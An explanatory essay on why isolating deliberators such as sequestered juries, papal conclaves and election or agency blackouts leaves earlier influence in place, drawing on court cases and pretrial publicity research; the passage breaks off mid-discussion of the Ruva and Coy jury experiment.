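# Why isolating deliberators at the end leaves earlier influence in place

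## What isolating decision-makers controls and what it leaves

Isolating decision-makers means cutting them off from outside influence while they decide, or shortly before. Judges isolate juries, and the Catholic Church isolates the cardinals who elect a pope. Many countries ban campaigning just before polling day, and some government agencies stop outsiders from lobbying officials in the days before a vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1907 that a verdict should come from evidence and argument in open court and not from any outside influence, "whether of private talk or public print". The U.S. Supreme Court called this its undeviating rule in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966).

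The closed phase is the period when decision-makers are isolated. Prior influence is whatever they absorb before it begins, and late influence is whatever would otherwise reach them during it. Isolation blocks late influence but does not remove what a juror read last month or what a voter has believed for ten years, and people who want to sway a decision can act before the closed phase begins. A citizens' assembly, a panel of citizens chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations, has the same problem. Organisers can collect the members' phones for a weekend, but a member who has talked with an AI system every day for years arrives with values that those conversations may have helped to form.

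### Four kinds of isolation

Sequestration keeps jurors together and away from news and outside contact, either for a whole trial or only for the deliberations. Under the Pennsylvania rule at issue in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Sutton* (1979), it covers each juror and alternate from acceptance until discharge, unless the judge starts it later or lifts it earlier. In the 1954 trial of Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor accused of murdering his wife, the jurors separated after each day of testimony, and at least seven of the twelve had a Cleveland newspaper delivered at home. The judge sequestered them only for the five days and four nights of deliberation. Even then, the bailiffs let them telephone their families and could hear only the jurors' end of the calls.

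The conclave is the closed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope. Pope John Paul II set out its modern rules in *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), parts of which have since changed. The electors are the cardinals who had not turned eighty before the papacy fell vacant. Under the 1996 text, the election starts fifteen to twenty days after the vacancy, and the electors are isolated from then until the result is publicly announced. During that time they may not write, telephone or send messages to anyone outside, except for grave and urgent reasons confirmed by a committee of cardinals. They may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. Anyone else in Vatican City who meets an elector, apart from approved staff, must not talk with him.

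A blackout is a period before a vote or decision in which campaigning or outside contact is banned. Elections Department Singapore describes one that runs from the eve of polling day to the close of the polls. Candidates, their agents and the third parties they authorise may not campaign or publish new advertising during this time, to give voters time to reflect. Most member states of the Council of Europe have a similar period, usually lasting a day, according to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law. Some countries extend the silence to the media. *News Blackouts*, an entry in ACE's online encyclopaedia of elections, gives France and Israel as examples and says the arrangement is often voluntary. Voters can still talk, read and argue during a blackout.

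Agencies have blackouts too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, calls its blackout before a vote the Sunshine period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sunshine period prohibition*, it begins the day after the agency announces that a matter is on its agenda and ends when the agency publishes its decision, drops the item or sends it back to staff. During this period, with some exceptions, outsiders may not make presentations on the matter, either privately or on the record. The FCC (1997) said the ban gives commissioners "a period of repose" in which to decide.

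An ex parte contact is an off-the-record communication between an outside party and an official who is deciding a matter. Congress has barred both outside parties and officials from making such contacts about the merits in agency proceedings that resemble trials, in a statute reprinted in Open Casebook's *APA §§ 554, 556, 557*. An official who receives a forbidden message must put it on the public record. The ban starts on a date the agency chooses, no later than when it gives notice of a hearing. For anyone who learns beforehand that the notice is coming, the ban starts when they learn it.

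Ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, has no such statutory ban. In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, reviewed the dangers of private contact in this kind of rulemaking: some groups get better access than others, officials may rely on information that nobody else has had a chance to answer, and a court reviewing the rule may never see that information. ACUS nevertheless advised agencies not to restrict contacts before publishing a proposal, because early conversations help them gather information and build consensus.

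### The case for isolation

American courts do not use sequestration to undo what jurors learned before a trial, and they have reasons for guarding the trial itself most closely. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Williams* (1978), a federal appeal from Georgia, illustrates those reasons. Four law officers were being retried over the beating of a maintenance worker after a judge had set aside their first convictions. During the retrial, a local television station reported those convictions. Five jurors knew of the broadcast, and two of them had seen at least part of it. Both said it would not influence their decision, but the appeals court reversed the conviction of the one defendant who appealed.

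The judges applied a stricter standard to news during a trial than to pretrial publicity because they thought a juror is far more likely to remember a report that appears during the trial, and may be more inclined to seek it out once personally involved in the case. They also reasoned that a judge who finds prejudice before the trial can postpone or move it, but one who finds it halfway through has to ask whether a fair trial is still possible.

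The Supreme Court had similarly matched remedies to the timing of publicity in Sheppard's case. If news before a trial is likely to prevent a fair one, the judge should postpone the trial until the threat abates or transfer it to a county with less coverage. If publicity during the proceedings threatens fairness, the remedy is a new trial. The Court added that the trial judge should have raised sequestration with the lawyers without waiting for them to ask. In *Sutton*, the Pennsylvania court distinguished more sharply between changing venue to find impartial jurors and sequestering jurors to keep them impartial after the lawyers have finished questioning them.

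Isolation may also weaken the influence of news that jurors saw before the trial. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court listed ways to counter pretrial publicity: moving the trial, postponing it, questioning prospective jurors closely (voir dire), and firmly instructing jurors to decide on the evidence alone. The justices wrote that sequestration "insulates jurors only after they are sworn", but also makes the effect of earlier publicity more likely to fade. Sequestered jurors have time to forget the earlier coverage, with no new reports to remind them of it.

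This is a good answer to critics who fault sequestration for not doing what courts never intended it to do, but it depends on the other remedies working. Hardaway and Tumminello, in *Pretrial Publicity in Criminal Cases of National Notoriety*, argue that moving a trial achieves nothing when the whole country has followed the story. Flynn (1993), in *Prejudicial Publicity in Criminal Trials*, reports doubts about all the usual measures, but also the view that the problem is exaggerated. Outside the courtroom, there is often no other remedy. Conclaves are not moved to places where the candidates are unknown, and voters are not questioned about bias before they vote. John Paul II could only urge the cardinals not to let friendship, aversion or the suggestions of the mass media guide their choice.

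The opinion in *Williams* also contains material for the other side. The Fifth Circuit supported its claim about memory with a law review article rather than a measurement. The judges acknowledged studies finding that potentially prejudicial items appear considerably less often during trials than before them, so the early reports may have more influence in total even if each late one has more influence by itself. They also refused to rely on the two jurors' assurances because a report can affect a juror substantially without the juror noticing, a reason that applies to reports from before the trial as well.

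### A model of what isolation removes

A small model shows how much the sizes of these influences matter. It expresses a juror's belief in guilt as odds, so a 75% probability of guilt becomes odds of 3 to 1. Each influence multiplies the odds by a factor. A factor of 2 doubles them, a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a factor below 1 moves the juror towards acquittal.

*Final odds = starting odds × prior influence × evidence × late influence*

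The calculation has the same form as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, except that the factor for publicity reflects how far it moves the juror, whether or not it should. Isolation sets the last factor to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a juror starts at even odds and hears evidence that triples them. Prior publicity doubles the odds, and late publicity would multiply them by another 1.5. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

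| What moves the juror | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Evidence and prior publicity | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Evidence, prior publicity and late publicity | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Evidence and prior publicity that has faded by half | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| Evidence and prior publicity that has faded by three quarters | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |

Sequestration brings this juror from 90% back to 86%, and not to 75%. Publicity added fifteen percentage points, of which isolation removes about four.

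The last two rows allow for forgetting. Because the factors multiply, an influence is naturally measured by the logarithm of its factor, so that influences add. The half-life of an influence is the time this logarithm takes to halve. If the closed phase lasts one half-life, a prior factor of 2 shrinks to the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the juror ends at 81%. After two half-lives the factor is about 1.19 and the juror ends at 78%. Isolation accounts for only part of this decline, because jurors who sleep at home also forget. Sequestration helps by keeping new reports from refreshing their memories. A judge who sequesters a jury only for the last five days of a nine-week trial, as Sheppard's did, adds little of that protection.

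Four percentage points can still decide a case. Suppose the juror will convict at 88% or above. Late publicity then leads to a conviction, and sequestration prevents that. If the juror's threshold is 80%, the evidence alone would lead to an acquittal, but prior publicity is enough to convict even after its effect has faded by half.

Isolation works better with other numbers. With a prior factor of only 1.2 and a late factor of 3, which is closer to the situation described in *Williams*, sequestration takes the juror from 92% to 78%, most of the way back to where the evidence points. In this model, isolation always leaves prior influence in place, but the model can't show how large that influence is in actual jurors. Experimenters have studied that question with mock trials.

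### How prior influence survives

The simplest way earlier influence survives isolation is that people keep the beliefs it gave them. In *Sheppard*, the U.S. Supreme Court said trial judges should take strong measures partly because publicity is hard to erase from jurors' minds. A juror who read in July that the defendant had refused a lie detector test still knows it in December, even in a locked jury room. The prior factor in the model represents this kind of influence.

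People may also interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), local papers in Indiana had publicised a murder defendant's confession for months. Hardaway and Tumminello recount that eight of the twelve jurors seated thought the defendant guilty, and that some admitted it would take evidence to overcome their opinion. That admission shows only where the jurors began, but someone who waits for the defence to dislodge an opinion is likely to resolve ambiguous testimony in that opinion's favour. If evidence that favours guilt by 3 to 1 for a neutral juror does so by 4 to 1 for one who already suspects the defendant, the odds in the example rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, with no late publicity. The model treats its factors as independent, so it understates prior influence wherever earlier beliefs change how jurors weigh the evidence.

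Earlier influence can also determine which options are considered. John Paul II banned pacts and promises of votes, but he expressly allowed the cardinals to exchange views about the election while the papacy is vacant, so names can circulate before the first ballot. The effect is stronger in rulemaking because officials decide on a text. ACUS says early contacts help agencies write better proposals, which means the contacts shape what the proposals contain. A blackout before the final vote protects the choice among the remaining versions, but it cannot restore a version that was dropped months earlier. Even if every official has forgotten the conversation that led to the change, the draft still reflects it.

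### Displaced lobbying

Lobbyists can increase the amount of prior influence, which we have so far treated as fixed. Displaced lobbying is lobbying that moves to an earlier stage because a later one is closed.

Suppose a lobbyist has ten hours to spend on one decision. An hour in the final days is worth 1 unit of influence, and an hour two months earlier is worth 0.7, because officials will have forgotten some of what they heard by the time they vote. With no ban, the lobbyist spends all ten hours late and gets 10 units. If late contact is banned, the lobbyist spends them early and gets 7. The ban removes 3 of the 10 units, although a count of only the late meetings would show a fall from ten hours to none.

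The result depends on more than the 0.7. If the client responds to the lower return by paying for six hours instead of ten, influence falls to 4.2 units, and the ban looks much better. If early hours were worth more than late ones, a well-informed lobbyist would already be working early, and the ban would change very little.

Rule-writers know that people will use the time before a deadline, and sometimes they arrange for it. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) moved the start of the Sunshine period to the day after the public notice so that parties would have enough time to make submissions first. An association of local telecommunications officials had supported the change as a fair warning to everyone to make final arguments. This is a reasonable way to treat the parties equally, and it also means that the agency expects some last-minute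 lobbying to move to before the period starts. The FCC also acknowledged that its decision-makers may still come across discussion of pending issues in the trade press and mass media during the Sunshine period.

Other rules try to limit influence before isolation begins. The statute on trial-like proceedings covers insiders who know that a hearing is coming. John Paul II barred cardinals, both before and during the conclave, from conveying a civil government's veto of a candidate. But these rules cover only particular acts by particular people. A general ban on influence would have to begin long before anyone knew what the decision was about, and it would cut off the information that ACUS wanted agencies to have.

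### What would refute the argument

The argument would fail for juries if prior influence faded fast enough. With a half-life of one week and four weeks between the last exposure and the verdict, the doubling in the example shrinks to a factor of about 1.04, and the juror ends at 76%, one point above the figure for evidence alone. The argument would also fail if evidence and discussion corrected the earlier influence. Jurors who hear a witness contradict a pretrial story may drop the story altogether, which would return the prior factor to 1 however recent the exposure. Very strong evidence would also leave prior influence with little effect, since at odds of 100 to 1 a doubling from publicity moves the juror only from 99% to 99.5%.

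The effect of a ban on late lobbying depends on how much less influence an early hour has than a late one. If a late hour carries 1 unit of influence and an early hour carries 0.1, ten hours moved earlier by the ban carry 1 unit instead of 10, so the ban removes nine tenths of the influence it was meant to stop.

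## Experiments and court records on publicity before a trial

Pretrial publicity (PTP) threatens a verdict only if its influence lasts until the jurors vote. Researchers usually test this with mock jurors, volunteers who read news about a case, follow a shortened trial and say how they would vote. Many of these experiments leave only hours or days between the news and the verdict, and some judges distrust them. When Timothy McVeigh's lawyers asked to move the Oklahoma City bombing trial, Judge Matsch trusted his own experience as a trial lawyer more than research on "largely simulated trials". Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) recount that episode in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* and describe a study they ran to answer such doubts.

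### The Sean Bell shadow jury

New York police officers shot Sean Bell dead outside a nightclub in Queens on the night before his wedding. They had been watching the club to uncover a prostitution ring. One undercover officer thought he heard a friend of Bell's say he was going to his car for a gun. The officer called for back-up but approached Bell's car with his gun drawn without waiting for it. According to the defence, Bell and two friends saw an armed man coming and tried to drive away, and the car scraped the officer's leg. The officer and two colleagues who had just arrived in a van fired fifty shots. Both friends survived. Prosecutors charged three officers with manslaughter.

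The coverage was heavy, and some of it supported each side. The defence asked to move the trial because of it, and the prosecutors replied by citing reports that favoured the officers. The researchers could therefore compare people who had taken in opposite versions of the same case.

They used a shadow jury, a group that follows a real trial from outside and gives its own verdict. They recruited people eligible for jury service in two cities through Craigslist advertisements. The shooting took place about fourteen months before the trial. The 115 New Yorkers who finished the study had seen whatever coverage they came across on their own, and 85% of them knew the case. Only 5% of the 156 people who finished in Boston knew it, so the researchers could choose what publicity they saw. Two weeks before the trial began, they gave the Bostonians five or ten newspaper articles. Some received articles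 favouring the prosecution, others received articles favouring the defence, and a third group read unrelated news, according to Christine Ruva's review of the field in Miller and Bornstein's *Advances in Psychology and Law* (2018).

Participants in both cities then followed the trial online in six sessions over ten weeks. Researchers sat in court every day and wrote summaries of the testimony, which took about half an hour to read per session. After each session, the participants filled in a questionnaire and received the standard New York instruction to avoid news about the trial, which took the place of isolation. At the end they gave their verdicts, and the researchers asked what coverage they had seen during the trial.

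| Found the defendants guilty on at least one count | Publicity favoured the prosecution | Publicity favoured the defence |
|---|---|---|
| New York, ordinary exposure | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston, assigned articles | 62.8% | 40% |

The participants also rated the officers' guilt on a nine-point scale at each stage. The groups' ratings did not differ before they had read anything. A gap appeared after the opening statements and remained through the evidence, closing arguments and judge's instructions. The journal report, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), adds that people who had seen more publicity tended to be more biased, and that the effect of slant did not differ significantly between the two cities.

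The Boston result is the stronger evidence that publicity caused the difference, because the researchers decided who read what, while New Yorkers chose their own news. Someone who already distrusted the police may have sought out coverage hostile to the officers, and would have voted to convict even without it. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who published a reply alongside the article, warned that critics could read the New York results as showing only that people biased at the start stayed biased.

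The New York results are also weaker evidence about delay than they first appear. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod conclude that postponing a trial might not help, because publicity from fourteen months earlier still had an influence. But exposure only began fourteen months earlier, and a New Yorker could have read another article the week before the trial. The Boston interval was shorter but better defined, with about twelve weeks between the articles and the verdict.

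The 23-point gap in Boston is between two groups who had read opposite kinds of news, so it is larger than the effect of hostile coverage compared with none. Participants had about three hours of summaries instead of weeks of testimony. They were volunteers, and in New York 73% of them were women. Nobody kept them away from newspapers, so some late influence may have reached them despite the instruction, and the study cannot fully separate it from earlier influence.

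Repeatedly asking people for their opinion may also have helped to preserve it. In an experiment by Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998), negative publicity led to higher ratings of guilt after the trial only among participants who had stated a view before the trial. A person who has written down "guilty" may want to stay consistent. Locatelli (2011), in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, tested this explanation across 68 results from many experiments and found that asking beforehand made no difference overall. Repeated questioning is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap in the Bell study.

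### How news changes what jurors make of the evidence

Psychologists have proposed two main accounts of how publicity could still influence jurors after weeks of testimony. An invented case illustrates both. A restaurant owner is on trial for arson. Before the trial, a newspaper reported that the owner was deep in debt, but no witness mentions the debts. The jurors hear that the owner raised the fire insurance in the spring, that a neighbour saw the owner carry a heavy bag out of the building half an hour before the fire, and that an investigator could not tell whether a person or a faulty wire had started it.

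Under the story model, which Pennington and Hastie developed in the 1980s, jurors build a story of what happened, filling the gaps with what they already know, rather than adding up items of evidence one by one. A newspaper report that supplies a motive lets a juror connect three otherwise separate facts into a story: the owner needed money, bought more insurance, carried out the valuables and lit the fire. When the defence later calls an electrician to describe the wiring, the testimony does not fit a story that already seems complete, so the juror gives it little weight. Ruva's chapter in Miller and Bornstein cites an experiment by Schum (1993) in which 48% of participants either ignored testimony that conflicted with earlier evidence or interpreted it as agreeing with that evidence. Schum's participants had heard the earlier material as evidence, not as news, so the result supports the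 model only by analogy.

Predecisional distortion is the tendency of jurors who favour one side to judge each new piece of evidence as better for that side than it is, before they have reached a decision. In the arson case, the report about debts makes a juror lean slightly towards the prosecution. The juror then hears about the bag, which could have held valuables or the day's takings, and counts it mildly against the owner. The juror now favours the prosecution more strongly and confidently, so the next ambiguous item looks even worse for the owner. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that this distortion grew in mock jurors during a trial as they became surer which side would win.

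Suppose, in the odds model, that the three items are neutral, so a juror who starts at even odds and missed the news should still be at 50% after hearing them. A juror who read the report starts with doubled odds, then treats the items as if they multiplied the odds by 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, or about 2.2 in total. This juror ends at 4.4 to 1, or 81%. If the juror has completely forgotten the report by the time of the verdict, the factor of 2 disappears, but the factor of 2.2 from the misread evidence remains, and the juror is at 69%. Sequestration can give jurors time to forget the news without giving them any reason to reconsider testimony they heard while they still remembered it.

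Experiments support parts of this account. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough had mock jurors read articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated ones, a week before watching a videotaped murder trial. The articles changed the jurors' verdicts, their anger, their view of the defendant's credibility and how much they distorted the evidence. In this study and an earlier one by Hope and colleagues, statistical analysis linked distortion to part of the effect on verdicts. But the experimenters controlled only which articles jurors read, not how much they distorted the evidence. Jurors who had already made up their minds for some other reason might rate the evidence to match, which would produce much the same figures. A decade before the first of these experiments, Kerr (1994) noted in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* that there was good evidence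 that publicity biases verdicts, but far less on why. The newer work has added evidence on why, but has not settled the question.

The order in which people read conflicting reports may also matter, though the earlier report does not always have more influence. *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012) reports that people who read the same favourable and unfavourable articles in different orders reached different verdicts, and that the earlier articles influenced them more. In a similar experiment two years later, which Ruva describes in Miller and Bornstein, jurors’ ratings of guilt leaned towards whatever they had read last.

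Jurors can also misremember where they learned something. In the arson case, a juror may recall the owner's debts and believe that an accountant testified about them. This error is called source confusion. An instruction to consider only the evidence can't correct it, because the juror thinks the debts are part of the evidence. Several of Ruva's experiments found such errors. In one, reported in *From the Shadows into the Light* (2015), 320 university students read either negative publicity or unrelated crime stories a week before the trial. In another, which Locatelli describes, jurors who had discussed the case in a group mistook news for testimony, but those who had worked alone did not.

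On these accounts, news coverage can influence jurors who are honest and unaware of its effect. Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and other publicity researchers (2021) made this argument in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court, writing that biased jurors interpret information differently and may not recognise their own biases.

### What delay does

If influence fades, how quickly it does so probably depends on the kind of news. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, tested this with 617 adults from jury rolls and 14 students. They compared factual publicity with emotional publicity. The factual reports incriminated the defendant by describing previous convictions and physical evidence that the court would not admit. The emotional report, about a hit-and-run charge, contained nothing explicitly incriminating but was likely to arouse anger or other negative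 feelings. Some mock jurors watched the trial straight after the news, and others waited several days.

The wait removed the effect of the factual publicity but not that of the emotional publicity, and people who had seen the emotional kind remained more likely to convict. Kramer and colleagues called their support for delay tentative. If the result is right, a juror may forget within days what a report said about the evidence but still dislike the defendant at the end of a long trial.

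Wilson and Bornstein (1998), in *Methodological Considerations in Pretrial Publicity Research*, objected that emotional reports in such experiments were usually longer and more detailed than factual ones, so jurors might have learned more from them. They wrote reports of equal length about a woman who had stabbed her mother to death, in a case where jurors had to decide between murder and manslaughter. The factual and emotional versions each had eight damaging items, such as a failed lie detector test in the factual version and journals about dismembering bodies in the emotional one. In a pilot test, both versions received an average guilt rating of 7.45 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.39 for a neutral report, but readers found the emotional version more upsetting.

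When 88 students saw one of these reports and then a two-hour recording of the trial, both kinds of damaging publicity biased them, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Emotional news is therefore not always stronger at first, but the whole experiment took about three hours, too short a time to test whether its effect lasts longer.

A study of real exposure to publicity is consistent with Kramer's. Honess, Charman and Levi (2003), whose work Locatelli summarises, asked people what they remembered about an English fraud case, then showed them a six-hour re-enactment of the trial over several days. Those who had recalled emotional details, such as the effect on the victims, were more likely to convict. Recalling facts, such as the sums of money involved, made no difference. However, the researchers did not control what people remembered, and people who remember victims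 may be more likely to convict for other reasons.

Other experiments on delay test only one or two intervals each, which is too few to estimate a half-life for the effect of publicity. Davis (1986), cited by Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, found no difference in persistence between publicity seen immediately before the trial and publicity seen a week earlier. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), people who had read publicity an average of nine days before a murder trial were still more likely to convict.

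The Boston half of the Bell study makes a very short half-life hard to believe. If the influence of the articles had halved every week, about one four-thousandth of it would have been left after twelve weeks, yet the two groups still differed by 23 percentage points. Either the influence faded much more slowly or it had already shaped how participants understood the early testimony, and in both cases it lasted until the verdict.

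### The size of the average effect

A meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (1999) combined 44 tests from 23 studies, covering 5,755 people, and found that negative publicity made guilty judgements more likely. According to Ruva's summary in Miller and Bornstein, the effect was larger when more time had passed between the publicity and the judgement. Effects were also larger in studies that used real publicity and in surveys of the public. People in surveys have often followed a case for months, and they answer without having heard a trial. The finding about delay may therefore not contradict the idea that influence fades, because the people in studies with longer delays may simply have seen more coverage and less evidence.

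Locatelli reports a larger meta-analysis of 99 studies, carried out with Fulero and Kluwe. It measures the effect as a correlation between publicity and judgements of guilt, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.32 before a trial and 0.16 after it.

If half of a large group of mock jurors have read negative publicity, and half of the whole group vote to convict, a correlation of 0.16 means that 58% of those who read the publicity convict, compared with 42% of the others. At 0.32, the figures would be 66% and 34%. The gap after the trial, 58% against 42%, corresponds to multiplying the odds of a guilty vote by about 1.9. This is close to the doubling in the earlier example, although that example concerned one juror's belief rather than a group's votes.

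In these experiments, prior influence therefore usually remains after the trial, at about half its earlier strength. The figure is approximate because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies. Locatelli's interval for the average effect after a trial is 0.12 to 0.21, but the result of a single new study might fall anywhere from −0.22 to 0.55. An experiment could thus find no effect, or even a reversed one, even if the average effect is real.

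Effects after the trial were larger in homicide cases and when the evidence was of moderate strength. They were smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically, which supports critics who think simple experiments exaggerate the effects. Whether the mock jurors were students or members of the public made no significant difference.

*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, combined 98 effects and found that hostile publicity raised judgements of guilt and favourable publicity lowered them. Effect sizes differed between published and unpublished studies, which is a reason not to rely on journal articles alone.

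### Conviction rates in real trials

In *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes*, Bruschke and Loges (1999) compared the number of news stories about federal murder trials with the verdicts, rather than using mock jurors. Oregon State University, where Loges worked, published the conviction rates for more than 300 trials.

| News stories about the case | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
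| None | 79% |
| 1 to 5 | 92% |
| 6 to 10 | 68% |
| 11 or more | 82% |

Loges argued that if publicity led juries to convict, the conviction rate should rise with the number of stories, and it does not. The difference in conviction rates between trials with no coverage and those with the most was not statistically significant. Bruschke and Loges then studied more than 800 murder and bank robbery cases in Atlanta, Detroit and Los Angeles and again found no relation between coverage and convictions. They found longer sentences in cases with more publicity, though Loges thought this might reflect the nature of the crimes. To explain the verdicts, Loges pointed to the remedies that courts already use, including questioning jurors and sequestering them.

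Bruschke also criticises the experiments directly in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. He points out that real defendants often wait six months to two years between arraignment and trial, while participants in experiments wait weeks at most, so they have less time to forget. He cites a study by Neil Vidmar in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer seventeen times. Two weeks later, only one person could recall the name. Bruschke does not think any single flaw is fatal, but he thinks they all inflate the measured effect.

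This is a fair criticism of experiments that end the same afternoon. It applies less to the Bostonians, who gave their verdicts about twelve weeks after reading. A juror who can't name the drug dealer may also retain an impression of the case and recognise it when the trial begins. One who has forgotten where a fact came from may be more likely to mistake it for testimony. But no experiment described here assigned people their news and then waited a year for the verdict, so Bruschke's objection still applies to the long delays common in serious cases.

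He thinks the effect is weak but can occur. An experiment he published in 2016 found an effect for positive but not negative publicity, although people who saw negative coverage convicted more often than those who saw positive coverage. He called the evidence as a whole "still a little equivocal".

### Why experiments and court records disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from the number of trials. Published accounts differ on how many trials had no coverage. Oregon State University gives about half, while Loges gave 70% in WNYC Studios' *Jury Nullification*. Suppose 150 trials had no stories and a 79% conviction rate, and 50 had eleven or more stories and an 82% rate. The 95% margin of error would allow a true difference from 9 points lower to 15 points higher. The average laboratory effect multiplies the odds of conviction by 1.9, which would raise the rate from 79% to 88%. That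 9-point increase is well inside the range, so equal rates in a sample of this size would not contradict the experiments. The second study's 800 cases make chance a less convincing explanation.

Heavily covered cases also differ from ignored ones in ways that affect the verdict. Loges suggested that a routine case gets one story about the crime and another about the arrest, while coverage continues when there is controversy, often about the quality of the evidence. Weak evidence would then produce both more stories and fewer convictions, which could hide any tendency of publicity to increase convictions. Police and prosecutors may also put more work into a famous case and bring stronger evidence, which would raise the conviction rate even if no juror had seen the news. Bruschke and Loges did not measure the evidence, because doing so for 300 cases would have cost too much.

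Plea bargains create another kind of selection, because counts of jury verdicts leave out defendants who plead guilty. For example, 100 defendants whose cases received no publicity might all go to trial, half facing strong evidence and half facing weak evidence. If juries convict 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, the overall rate is 75%. For 100 similar defendants, publicity might raise those rates to 95% and 70%, and 40 of the 50 facing strong evidence might plead guilty because they think a trial is hopeless. Juries would then convict about 74% of the remaining 60. The conviction rate would be slightly lower even though publicity had made juries more likely to convict in both groups.

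Counting stories also mixes coverage that hurts the defendant with coverage that helps. Locatelli notes that Bruschke and Loges searched a news database for defendants' names and did not record whether the reports were hostile. In the Bell case, some reports favoured the prosecution and others the defence. If trials attracted both kinds equally, the number of stories could have no relation to verdicts even if every story influenced its readers. Most crime coverage is hostile to defendants, so this mixing cannot fully explain the lack of a relation. It matters most in famous cases where defence lawyers campaign in the media.

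An experimenter can show that news coverage changed verdicts by giving two groups the same trial but different coverage. This does not establish how often coverage changes verdicts in court, where jurors hear far more evidence and lawyers have removed some of the people who followed the case. Court records show what happened to real defendants, but not what the same jury would have done without the coverage. Kerr also pointed out that experiments cannot prove that publicity will bias the jury in any particular trial.

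Devine and colleagues (2009) tried to add the missing measure of how strong the evidence was. They collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in real criminal trials in Indiana, and asked the judges whether there had been significant pretrial publicity. Locatelli reports that publicity was related to verdicts even after the researchers allowed for the strength of the evidence. When they grouped the trials by strength of evidence, the relation was significant only in the moderate group. Temple Law School describes the same pattern for several other influences from outside the evidence. The pattern fits Kalven and Zeisel's 1966 liberation hypothesis, that jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side and are freer to follow other considerations when it does not.

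The Indiana study also has weaknesses. A judge's impression is a rough measure of what jurors had seen. Stetson University's *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023) explains that the researchers also recorded many other things, including the complexity of the case, the foreperson's race and gender and the lawyers' perceived competence. With so many comparisons, some relations will appear by chance. But the result agrees with Locatelli's finding that experiments with moderately strong evidence produce the largest effects, and it suggests how both sides could be right. If publicity raised the conviction rate by 15 points in the one trial in five where the evidence was ambiguous, and had no effect in the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 3 points, which is the difference Bruschke and Loges found between trials with no coverage and trials with the most.

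## Whether evidence and discussion in isolation correct earlier influence

Jurors in isolation hear evidence and then argue about it with people who may see the case differently, which could correct their earlier beliefs. American courts often assume that deliberation reduces bias from publicity, according to *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, Palo Alto University's summary of an experiment on the question.

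### What trial evidence corrects

*Biasing Impact of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Judgments* (Otto, Penrod and Dexter, 1994) tested how well evidence counters the effect of different kinds of news. The researchers showed 262 psychology students a recording of a real trial for disorderly conduct. Police had answered a report of a man arguing with his fiancée outside an apartment building. He had been drinking, swore at the officers and told them to leave. Five groups of students read newspaper articles about the incident, each with a different damaging item: a comment on the man's character, his police record, his low-status job, a weak statement by a neighbour, or a strong one. Both versions of the neighbour's statement were inadmissible in court. The remaining students read articles without a damaging item or saw only the trial.

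At first, the damaging news, especially the comment on character, made students more inclined to think the man guilty. The evidence weakened this bias but did not remove it. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod later described the result more narrowly, saying that two hours of evidence weakened the effect of the comment on character but did not change the effects of the neighbour's statements, the police record or the job.

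The trial was largely about how the man had behaved, so students could replace a reporter's opinion of him with their own, even though an opinion about someone's character sounds harder to correct than a fact. By contrast, courts usually keep a defendant's record from the jury, so nobody at the trial puts it in context. The comment on character also had the largest effect to begin with, so it had the most room to shrink. With an average of 37 students in each of seven conditions, the experiment was too small to rank the five items with much confidence.

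Otto and colleagues also found that the news comment on character and the neighbour's statements changed students' first impression of the man's guilt, which then affected how they assessed the evidence. The story model predicts this pattern. The police record apparently influenced the students by making them see the man as a criminal.

### Juries that have all read the same news

In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy (2020) studied discussion as well as evidence. They had 495 students read news articles, return a week later to watch a filmed trial, and deliberate on 96 juries of four to six people. The film came from the real trial of Debra Cummings, a babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy in 1990. She said he had fallen off a couch.

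About a third of the students read articles that incriminated the babysitter, including a report that another child had died in her care. Another third read articles that cast suspicion on the boy's parents, with claims that they had criminal pasts and had shown little concern about his injuries. The rest read unrelated crime stories. On half the juries, all members had read the same kind of article. The other half mixed readers of two kinds in roughly equal numbers. This made six combinations, with 16 juries in each. The students gave private verdicts before and after discussion, and each jury also gave a joint verdict.

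Before the discussion, jurors who had read about the babysitter were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had read about the parents were the least likely. University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt* reports that when everyone on a jury had read about the parents, discussion strengthened the bias by making members even less likely to vote guilty, and all of these juries acquitted. These jurors also rated the parents as less credible than did jurors on mixed juries who had read the same articles.

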